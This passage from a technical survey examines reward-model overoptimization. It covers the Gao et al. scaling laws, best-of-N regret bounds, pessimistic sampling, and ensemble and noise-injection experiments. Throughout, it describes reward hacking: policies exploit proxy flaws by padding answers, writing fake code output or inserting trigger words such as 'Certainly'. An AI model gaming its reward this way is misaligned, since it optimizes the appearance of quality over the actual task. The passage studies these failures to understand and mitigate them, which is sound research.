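Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as size grew. In reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, with only β varying. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization.

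Making the policy larger had less effect than the researchers expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

### How they interpret α and β

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients with Garrabrant's taxonomy. If the error were independent normal noise, the expected gold reward would be a fixed fraction of the proxy reward. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, so with regressional error alone, the gold reward would also grow linearly in d, but with a lower slope. They therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

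A straight line never turns down, so they attribute the downward bend, and therefore β, mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit. On this interpretation, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

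They draw a practical conclusion about collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose the optimizer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and after each round somebody labels new answers and trains a new proxy. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabeling therefore adds βd log k, which reduces the damage from the β term but leaves the α term unchanged, so fresh labels would help against extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. They note that this can hold only up to some number of rounds, since the formula would otherwise imply unlimited gains.

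The second half of that conclusion follows from the assumption that α stays constant. Fresh labels also add to the total training data, which should reduce the proxy's noise as well as improve its coverage.

Treating α as a separate quantity in the reinforcement learning curve is also a problem. Measuring KL divergence in bits instead of nats multiplies d by about 1.2. In the best-of-n formula, this only rescales α and β. In the reinforcement learning formula, the new α is (α + 0.18β)/1.2, while the proxy's slope is only divided by 1.2. The gap between the two shrinks, so part of what counted as regressional in nats counts as extremal in bits. The gain from relabeling, βd log k, is the same in either unit, but the size of the part that relabeling supposedly can't affect depends on the unit.

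### Does a fall in true value imply unfamiliar answers?

Gao and colleagues prove that the gold reward must rise with the proxy reward if the gold reward is normally distributed and the error is independent of it and either normal or very small. The gold reward fell, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong or another kind of Goodhart was at work. They state both possibilities and "expect" extremal Goodhart to be primarily responsible.

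The later theorem of Gui and colleagues, on independent error with a log-concave density, strengthens the argument by elimination, but it does not rule out uneven noise, heavy-tailed noise or errors linked to true value. For example, fitting the best-of-n formula to the true values in the previous section's mixture of mild and severe noise, between n = 10 and n = 10,000, gives α ≈ 1.6 and β ≈ 0.5, even though the noisy candidates need not be unfamiliar. The fit is loose because true value drops more abruptly in the mixture than in a parabola. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found are therefore some evidence against that particular mixture, though a wider range of noise levels might produce a smoother decline.

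Gao and colleagues did not measure how unfamiliar the winning answers were. For best-of-n, there is some reason to doubt that they were very unfamiliar, because the answers in the training comparisons were sampled from the policy, as were the best-of-n candidates. If it was the same policy, the 90,000 training comparisons contained up to 180,000 of its answers, and about 180 of those would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts. The winner of 1,000 draws is a rare answer, but the proxy would have trained on others that ranked about as high. At n = 60,000, only about three training answers would rank as high as the winner. Extremal Goodhart is a more natural explanation for reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write answers that it would almost never have written before.

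They do print the winning answers to one question, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for a proxy with 12 million parameters. With 10 draws, the winner was "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a much higher proxy score and a gold reward well below average. With 30,000 draws, it was a description of a pothole, with the highest gold reward of all. The bad winners look to a person like ordinary wrong answers rather than strange text. This is weak evidence because it covers a single question and because text that looks ordinary to people may still be unusual for a small reward model.

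A more informative test would be whether the gold reward falls below zero, the initial policy's average. Both fitted curves do if extended far enough. As the previous section explained, selection with independent noise can't do worse on average than a random draw, even if the noise is uneven or heavy-tailed, so gold rewards reliably below zero would rule out independent noise. They would not by themselves show that the answers were unfamiliar, because an error that favors bad answers can also affect common ones.

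*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small calculation in which two proxies overrate different outputs. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that were initially rare. As optimization gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that was common from the start, and the true reward falls from the beginning. Strong optimization does harm in both cases, but only the rare errors produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed. If this carries over to real reward models, a rise and fall is evidence against a large error on common answers, but it doesn't distinguish unfamiliar answers from noisy ones.

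### Replications

Others have found the same rise and fall in different settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics (checklists of criteria) as the reward for reinforcement learning on medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In that work, "out-of-distribution" means that the gold scores came from a different benchmark than the training questions, not that the model's answers were unusual.

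Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used up to 8,192 draws per prompt. The highest gold reward at any n grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while log M explained 99.0%.

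Their explanation doesn't mention unfamiliar inputs. They model the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and nobody can expect to gain more than the best of 2M draws would give. In the simplest case, where every answer is a possible answer to every prompt, the gain over the base policy is at most

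σ√(2 log(1 + 2M))

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random numbers.

The theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it, so it gives the noise view less support than it seems to. The proxy in the proof is the average true value given all the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward, so the model by itself predicts a plateau. The limit also depends on coverage. An answer that appears in no comparison is worth only the average in expectation, however high an imperfect proxy scores it. This is at least compatible with the view that trouble starts with answers the comparisons don't cover.

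Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested relabeling in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They ran four rounds of labeling, reward model training and policy training, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, as the derivation by Gao and colleagues suggests. The gains became small after the third round for most methods, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method they tried.

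Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best by far. Training on only the latest labels, which covered the answers that the current policy was writing, did much worse, though one might have expected those labels to be enough if unfamiliarity were the whole problem. The evidence is mixed, because pooling the rounds gives a larger dataset, which should reduce noise, and covers a wider variety of answers, which should reduce unfamiliarity.

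### Direct measurements of unfamiliarity

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, come closest to filling the gap. They used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion. Each proxy also learned to predict the next token in its own training data. The researchers called an answer unsupported if the proxy gave any token in it a probability below about 1 in 10,000. This measures novelty relative to the proxy's training data.

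The share of unsupported answers rose during reinforcement learning. To test the proxy, the researchers paired each answer with one that the initial policy had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. In three runs, the two models agreed on 76%, 72% and 75% of the pairs with supported answers, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58%, 62% and 59% of the pairs with unsupported answers.

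This is what the extremal view predicts, but two other explanations could account for part of the difference.

The first is length. An answer counts as unsupported if any one of its tokens is improbable, so longer answers are more likely to count. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being improbable, about 10% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers would be unsupported. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the answers grew almost to the maximum length of 512 tokens. The "unsupported" label may therefore partly reflect length, and reward models often overrate long answers.

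The other problem is that unsupported answers were more common late in training, when the proxy probably scored the new answer above the initial one in nearly every pair. The proxy's accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the gold model also scores the new answer higher, and that share drops whenever the gold reward drops, whatever the cause. Comparing supported and unsupported answers of similar length from the same stage of training would remove both problems.

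*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) takes a different measurement, using a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into an internal representation. Across 15 datasets and four language models, answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers in this representation, while normal answers written after reinforcement learning stayed close to those written before it. However, InfoRM computes its scores from the same representation, so an answer with an extreme score tends to look extreme there too. The study also compared answers with those of the earlier model, not with the reward model's training data.

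The best evidence for the extremal view may be an intervention by Dai and colleagues. During training, they gave any unsupported token the lowest possible value and left all other tokens' values unchanged. With all three proxies, the gold reward then kept rising along with the proxy reward, while most of the five comparison methods still overoptimized. The new method also kept working at KL divergences where an ordinary penalty on distance from the initial policy had failed, so it did more than keep the policy close to its starting point.

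They repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. After 158 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy won only 47% of comparisons with its starting point, a shortfall that could be due to chance. With the penalty on unsupported tokens, it won 62%. Avoiding tokens that were rare in the reward model's training data clearly helped, but the penalty also stopped the answers from growing to the maximum length, so some of the improvement may have come from shorter answers.

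## The view that failures lie at rare but reachable inputs

The tokens that Dai and colleagues penalized were rare but not impossible. A third view treats such cases as typical. It holds that serious proxy failures mostly involve answers that the base policy occasionally writes, but so rarely that the proxy's average error is a poor guide to the proxy's error on them. On this view, sorting selected answers into ordinary and alien ones misses the main case, an answer that the base policy is unlikely to write but that strong selection finds.

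### Garrabrant's circle, with numbers

Garrabrant's own illustration of extremal Goodhart, the normal distribution cut off at a circle, fits this view well. Let U and V be standard normal with correlation 0.5, and delete every point more than 3 units from the origin. This removes only 1.8% of the points and lowers the correlation among the rest to 0.46. Someone who checked the proxy on a random sample would see nothing odd. The effect on best-of-n is large all the same:

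| n | Winner's expected V, no boundary | Winner's expected V, inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

For a given U, the circle limits V to between −√(9 − U²) and +√(9 − U²). At U = 2 that range is wide, and the expected V is 0.87, slightly below the 1.0 expected without the circle. At U = 2.9 the range is only ±0.77, and the expected V is 0.31 instead of 1.45. True value peaks near n = 70 and then declines towards zero.

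Before any selection, about 7 in 100,000 points have U above 2.9. These points are in the distribution's support, but a pool of 100 has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

The winner's V ends at zero, the average of a random draw, only because the circle's rightmost point lies at V = 0. If the rightmost possible point were below V = 0, strong selection would end up worse than no selection.

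### What average error leaves open

Huang and colleagues developed a theory of best-of-N that makes "rare" precise. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error, ε², on the base policy's answers. An answer with base probability b and error X contributes b·X² to that average, so X can be at most ε/√b. With ε = 0.01 and true values between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.1 on an answer that the base policy writes once in 100 tries, but can reach 1, the whole range, on an answer it writes once in 10,000.

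In the three-answer example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the rare answer that causes best-of-100 to fail contributes only 2.5% of the proxy's mean squared error. An engineer trying to reduce that error would start with the two common answers, which the proxy already ranks correctly.

The theory also uses a coefficient, C, to measure how well the base policy covers the answers of a better policy that one would like to match. Huang and colleagues divide the better policy's probability for each answer by the base policy's, then average this ratio over the better policy's answers, so a high C means poor coverage. For example, if the better policy always gives one correct answer, and the base policy gives that answer once in 50 tries, C is 50.

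Their main result bounds the regret, which is how far the winner's expected true value falls short of the better policy's. Up to constant factors, and once N is large enough relative to C, regret is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R is the range of true values. The first term is the risk that no good answer turned up, and it shrinks with N. The second is the cost of trusting the proxy's errors, and it grows. With R = 1, C = 50 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal near N = 800 if one ignores the constants. By N = 10,000 the second term has reached 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

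The second term has a short derivation. Let b(y) be the probability that the base policy writes answer y in one draw, and s(y) the probability that best-of-N returns it. Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N·b(y). So s(y)/b(y) is at most N for every answer. The winner's average absolute error is

Σ s(y)·|X(y)| = Σ b(y) · [s(y)/b(y)] · |X(y)|

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

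√( Σ b(y)·[s(y)/b(y)]² ) · √( Σ b(y)·X(y)² )

The second factor is ε. The sum inside the first factor is Σ s(y)·[s(y)/b(y)], the average under s of a ratio that never exceeds N, so the first factor is at most √N. The product is therefore at most ε√N, or √(N·ε²).

The argument relies only on the fact that N draws can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, so it holds whether or not errors are random, independent of V or light-tailed.

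### Where the worst case puts the errors

Huang and colleagues also proved that the second term cannot be improved in general. For each N, they construct a problem with three possible answers. The most likely answer is worthless, and a perfect answer has probability 1/C. The third has probability 1/(2N), and the proxy gives it the top score, although its true value is lower than that score by ε√N or 1, whichever is smaller. This third answer appears among N draws at least 39% of the time, and best-of-N always returns it when it does. It contributes at most N·ε²/(2N), or ε²/2, to the mean squared error, so the proxy still meets its accuracy target.

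An error always does the most harm on answers just common enough for the search to find. With ε = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the worst case is an answer that has probability 1 in 2,000 and a proxy score that is too high by 0.32. At N = 10,000, it is an answer that has probability 1 in 20,000 and a proxy score that is too high by 1.

The construction moves the trap whenever N changes, but a real reward model's flaws stay in the same places. If all the error fell on one overrated answer with probability p, the expected loss would grow roughly in proportion to N until N approached 1/p, and then level off. So √N is an envelope over many possible reward models and doesn't predict the curve for any one of them.

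Any single long text has a probability far below 1 in 20,000. So for language models, the trap is better understood as a family of answers that share a flaw and have a combined probability of about 1 in 20,000.

A second construction, with infinitely many answers, again puts the large error on an answer with a probability of a few in N. It shows that best-of-N can do worse than the theoretical optimum even with the ideal N. As the reward model's error ε falls, the best loss that best-of-N can guarantee shrinks like ε^(2/3), whereas the optimal loss shrinks like ε. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would then reduce best-of-N's guaranteed loss only a hundredfold.

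Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, attribute that gap to the choice of measures. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the winner, and people usually judge answers by comparing them rather than scoring them. So Sriraman and Block measure a reward model by how often it misjudges a pair of the base policy's answers, and a selection method by how often its output beats a random answer from the base policy. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by those measures.

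The decline at large N remains after the change of measures. To see why, suppose one answer in 10,000 is terrible but gets the top score. A random pair includes such an answer about 0.02% of the time, so the reward model can judge 99.98% of pairs correctly. Best-of-100,000 would still return a terrible answer almost every time.

Yano and colleagues make a related point about questions with right and wrong answers. Let p be the chance that one draw is right, and q the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Best-of-2 is right with probability p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p exactly when q is above one half. The pairwise accuracy q therefore determines whether the second draw helps, while the upper tails of the two score distributions determine what happens after many draws. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, so best-of-n accuracy may rise at first and fall later,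 or fall at first and recover later.

They propose to stop sampling before the decline, by fitting two bell curves to the unlabeled scores and estimating where the wrong answers overtake the right ones. This might work when the wrong answers as a group have more widely spread scores than the right ones. It seems unlikely to catch a flaw that occurs in one answer in 10,000, because the bulk of the scores determines the fit.

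*Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives how a proxy's errors affect the trade-off between true value and KL divergence, and finds that errors on answers of high true value matter most. With such errors, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse. This agrees with the third view if excellent answers are rare under the base policy. But the trap in the three-answer construction can be a worthless answer, so accuracy on excellent answers would not rule it out.

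### A sampler with a cap

The √(N·ε²) term grows with N because best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by up to N. A possible remedy is a method with a fixed limit on that multiplier, which would stop the term from growing with N.

Huang and colleagues designed such a method and called it InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to return each answer with its base probability multiplied by

max(0, (U − λ)/β)

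The user chooses β, which sets the degree of caution. The algorithm draws N answers and calculates the cut-off λ that makes these multipliers average 1. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh random draw.

With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier cannot exceed 11. If a trap has a base probability of 1 in 20,000, the ideal version of the sampler returns it at most about once in 1,800 tries, however large N is. Best-of-100,000 would return it more than 99% of the time.

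The sampler works without identifying which answers are traps. It maximizes the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This divergence grows with the square of the probability ratios, so it penalizes concentrating probability on rare answers. The method counts as a form of pessimism because the mean squared error constrains errors least on those answers. The more familiar KL penalty is much weaker here. With the same β, the sampler can favour the highest score over the lowest by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

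Huang and colleagues proved that with the right β, their sampler's regret is at most a constant times √(C·ε²), which matches the best that any method can guarantee. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. However, the sampler also limits how strongly it can favour a rare answer that really is excellent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) stays closer to ordinary best-of-n and proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the selection strength at which true value peaks.

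### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions, and MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. They used four reward models with 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single random answer, when the base policy was Mistral-7B and the pool had 8,192 answers.

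| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with the smallest reward model, OASST, but lowered accuracy somewhat with ArmoRM, as one would expect if ArmoRM's highest-scoring answers were mostly right. For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for every answer from another base policy. The highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one, so no amount of sampling from that pool would cause a failure.

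The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because they picked the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N did about as well. Their theory predicts this for questions whose answers are simply right or wrong, where the second construction's gap does not arise.

The −12% on GSM8K has a standard error of about 2 points, so best-of-N was reliably worse than picking an answer at random. Independent noise can't cause that, however heavy its tails, so OASST's largest errors must have favoured wrong answers. The experiments tracked accuracy and scores, but not how probable each kind of winning answer was under the base policy. The results are therefore consistent with the third view but don't test its central claim.

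### When the limits of the possible turn a proxy around

In Garrabrant's circle, a boundary on what is possible causes the failure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues found the same mechanism in small simulated worlds, where an agent chooses actions to move between a limited number of states.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, so expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a fixed direction, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that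 direction.

If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart, an optimizer that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually it hits a face and can't continue, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

In two dimensions, the true reward can fall only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. Suppose the proxy points 20° to one side of the perpendicular and the true reward 10° to the other side, so they are 30° apart. Before the optimizer reaches the face, each unit of movement raises the true reward by cos 30°, or 0.87. Along the face, each unit raises the proxy by sin 20°, or 0.34, and lowers the true reward by sin 10°, or 0.17.

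The optimizer may hit many faces in succession. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the proxy's rate of improvement never increases as this happens, so the faces it meets are increasingly close to perpendicular to the proxy. Declines therefore become more likely as optimization continues.

They tested this on grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, making proxies by mixing a random true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell at some point as they optimized the proxy harder. That figure includes very small declines and depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often language models fail. Proxies further from the true reward caused larger declines, but the number of states made little difference.

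If one knows an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, one can stop optimizing as soon as the proxy's rate of improvement drops below a threshold set by that angle. In the experiments, this prevented every decline in true reward. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the achievable true reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because the rule stops optimization when any reward function within that angle of the proxy might fall.

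In these failures, the proxy is the same imperfect weighted sum everywhere, with no noise and no remote region where it starts to malfunction. Before optimization, the agent acts completely at random, so it already has some chance of following any path the final policy takes. Each step on such a path is ordinary, but in a grid with five possible actions, the random agent would follow a particular ten-step path only about once in 10 million tries.

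### Is this a third kind of failure?

The winner is rare in one sense by definition, because it is selected for its high score. The winner of 1,000 draws nearly always scores in the top 1% of what the base policy writes, even if the proxy's errors are independent noise. The third view is substantive only if the bad winners are also rare in some other respect, such as a format, a line of reasoning or a trick that few answers share. Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't require this. The noisy 1% of candidates in the earlier mixture were rare, reachable and harmful, but they didn't have to differ from the others in any other way.

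The view describes where errors do damage under strong selection but does not specify what kind of errors they are, so it does not refute the split between regressional and extremal Goodhart. It does rule out some possibilities, such as a large error on a common answer, which would do harm from the first few draws.

This view mainly makes the account of extremal Goodhart more precise. Garrabrant already observed that cases with a very high proxy value may be so few that the proxy can fail in all of them without disturbing the overall correlation. Huang and colleagues' bound quantifies that idea. It also shows that an extremal failure can occur within the familiar distribution, on a one-in-20,000 answer from the base policy.

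Some readers of Garrabrant's taxonomy have argued that regressional and extremal Goodhart are the same error in different degrees. For example, a person might treat agreement from others as a sign of being right. Relying too much on colleagues with the same training looks regressional, and relying on an exact copy of oneself looks extremal, but in both cases a shared background produces the agreement. Even if this argument is right, both terms can be kept, because few people need to be warned about relying on exact copies of themselves.

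The circle example gives this argument some support. Moving the boundary from 3 units to 4 moves the peak from about 70 draws to several hundred. Someone who drew at most 100 candidates would see an ordinary regressional shortfall with the wider circle and the start of a decline with the narrower one, though the distributions are otherwise identical.

Garrabrant replies that nobody can completely separate the types, because regressional error is always present, but that a boundary changes what optimization does. Inside the circle, every increase in the pool beyond about 70 draws worsens the expected result.

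The reply seems right that the reversal is important, but unequal noise can also cause one, so a reversal doesn't separate the two types as neatly as the reply suggests.

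## Whether the winning errors are random or systematic

If uneven noise and hard limits can both make true value fall, we can't tell from the shape of the curve which one did, so we have to examine the errors behind the winning scores. Under the noise explanation, these errors are essentially luck, and another reward model would probably not repeat them. Under the extremal explanation, they usually arise because a pattern that held in familiar cases fails outside them.

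### What noise can mean in a fixed model

A trained reward model is a fixed function, so if it scores an answer two points too high, it will do so every time, and averaging repeated scores won't reduce the error. This is unlike ordinary noise, such as the error of a bathroom scale that gives a slightly different reading each time.

Noise in a reward model can mean wrong training labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes that human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. Noise can also mean that a model trained on a different sample of comparisons, or with a different random seed, would have given the same answer a different score. Or it can mean only that nothing recognizable about an answer predicts whether the model overrates it.

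The formulas for best-of-n with independent noise assume only that the errors follow no pattern. They treat the errors on n different answers as n random draws. The same error would repeat if an answer were scored again, but this makes no difference because best-of-n scores each answer once. Repetition matters more in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes what it writes in response to earlier scores. The policy can repeatedly exploit an error that follows a pattern, whereas a patternless error on one answer doesn't help it with the next question.

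The standard example of a systematic error is length bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it among the most prominent biases of language models that act as judges, which often favor longer answers regardless of quality. This bias can affect ordinary inputs. If a reward model adds half a point for every extra hundred words, it will rank a padded 300-word answer above a 200-word answer that is 0.4 points better, even if its training data contained thousands of answers of both lengths. So an error can be systematic without being extremal, and neither the noise view nor the extremal view describes that case well.

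### Injecting errors into a perfect checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of error separately. In the paper, an error is random if it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is right. Otherwise it is systematic. By this definition, a fixed reward model has no random errors, and the nearest equivalent is errors with no pattern.

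Researchers trained two small language models by reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could choose which errors to add to its verdicts. When the checker randomly misjudged 20% or 50% of either the right or the wrong answers, the models mostly learned more slowly but ended at a similar level.

A short calculation in a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explains why. Let the checker accept wrong answers with probability a and reject right ones with probability b. The expected reward is then a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. The training method compares answers to the same question with one another, so only the difference matters:

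(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = b = 0.4, the signal has a fifth of its full strength but still points the right way.

Systematic errors had very different effects. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text and make up the output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model opened with that word and then mostly did the sum properly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

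The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers within some margin of the right one caused a plateau. Accepting only those on one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but led to a worse result, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Egashira and colleagues also tried many three-token trigger phrases that the starting model used in 5% to 15% of its answers. The result depended on how common the phrase was and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse. The starting model already wrote such answers, so serious failures don't require unfamiliar inputs. But the researchers chose these errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often real proxies fail this way.

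Random error is not always harmless either. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, against 75.9% without flips. But another model of similar size collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where the calculation above predicts only slower learning. In a third experiment, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though the training setup may explain part of the larger losses.

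### Wrong labels in the training data

Those experiments corrupted the reward directly, while *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* corrupted the labels used to train its proxies. The proxies had 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model. The researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels in half of the datasets. They trained each version with four seeds and ran best-of-n on 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt.

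Overoptimization was worse with flipped labels and more visible with less data, but it also appeared in some runs with clean labels. In other runs, the true reward fell as soon as n exceeded 1. In a few, it fell or stayed flat at first and then rose suddenly at large n.

The researchers suggest that scarce data may make a proxy's errors vary more sharply from answer to answer, so a small n can produce a deceptive gain before the decline. With plenty of data, they suggest, the errors may surface early, and the true reward falls at once. This seems incomplete because it doesn't explain why a proxy with more training data should pick worse answers than a random draw.

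The comparison shows that label noise can add to the damage, but not how. Random flips don't favor any kind of answer. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, an answer that should win 90% of its comparisons will win 70%, and one that should win 60% will win 55%. The answers keep the same order, and the flips only make the estimates less precise. When both answers in a comparison are equally likely to be the better one, a correct label carries one bit of information, while a label with a 25% chance of being wrong carries 0.19 bits. So 46,000 labels with flips carry about as much information as 8,700 clean ones.

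Flipping labels is therefore much like shrinking the dataset. A smaller dataset makes scores more variable everywhere, which fits the noise view, and leaves more kinds of answers without any comparison, which fits the extremal view. Neither change distinguishes between the two views.

Declines with noise-free labels, such as those Gao and colleagues found, show that wrong labels aren't the only cause. Variation between models could also contribute, since a proxy trained on 10,000 correct comparisons would give different scores if it had been trained on another 10,000. The declines don't show that unfamiliar answers are a cause, because a network with 44 million parameters may be too simple to reproduce a much larger gold model's scores even on familiar answers.

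### What averaging removes

Ensembles of reward models give a more direct test. Write the error of model j on some answer as c + u_j, where c is common to all the models and the u_j are independent. Averaging J models leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

so it removes luck and keeps whatever the models have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of models. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, then J models are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four models are worth 1.6, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

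In the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language models, Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed. Averaging the five scores prevented any decline in best-of-n performance up to 12,500 draws when the labels were clean, but overoptimization still occurred when 25% of the labels were wrong. This is probably because all five proxies learned from the same wrong labels, so noise in the labels would become an error they shared.

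Two rules that were more cautious avoided the decline even then. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance among the scores. Their success fits either view, though, because reward models may disagree most about answers unlike their training data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, created more variety. They repeated pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text, with five different seeds. They then trained each of the five networks as a reward model with five further seeds. On ordinary test comparisons, the 25 resulting models were almost equally accurate. The researchers used each model to pick the best of n summaries and had the other models rescore the winners. These are the average scores for the largest models, with 3 billion parameters:

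| n | Selecting model | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining | Share of gain confirmed by different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 76% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 76% |

About a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the selecting model or its pretraining, and roughly half of that quarter disappeared only when the pretraining differed too. The share in the last column, calculated from the published averages, barely changes. Across two tasks and three model sizes, the share fell by less than four percentage points between n = 2 and the largest pool (64 or 32). Equal, independent normal noise would produce a constant share, for the same reason that shrinkage multiplies every score by the same number.

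This is good evidence that luck causes much of the overestimate in small pools. But a flaw that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would rarely appear among 64 draws. The confirmed three quarters may also include errors shared by all the models, which learned from the same preference data.

Reinforcement learning exposed some of those shared errors. An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining was more robust than a single model, but policies still learned to produce answers that every member overrated. Summaries doubled in length, becoming far longer than those in the preference data. In a dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%.

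Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy reaches regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. That explanation fits the long summaries better than the lists, because the list format was familiar from the preference data. About 8% of the answers there were lists, with the same share among preferred and rejected answers. The lists that the policy produced late in training may still have been unusual in other respects.

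### Later work on ensembles

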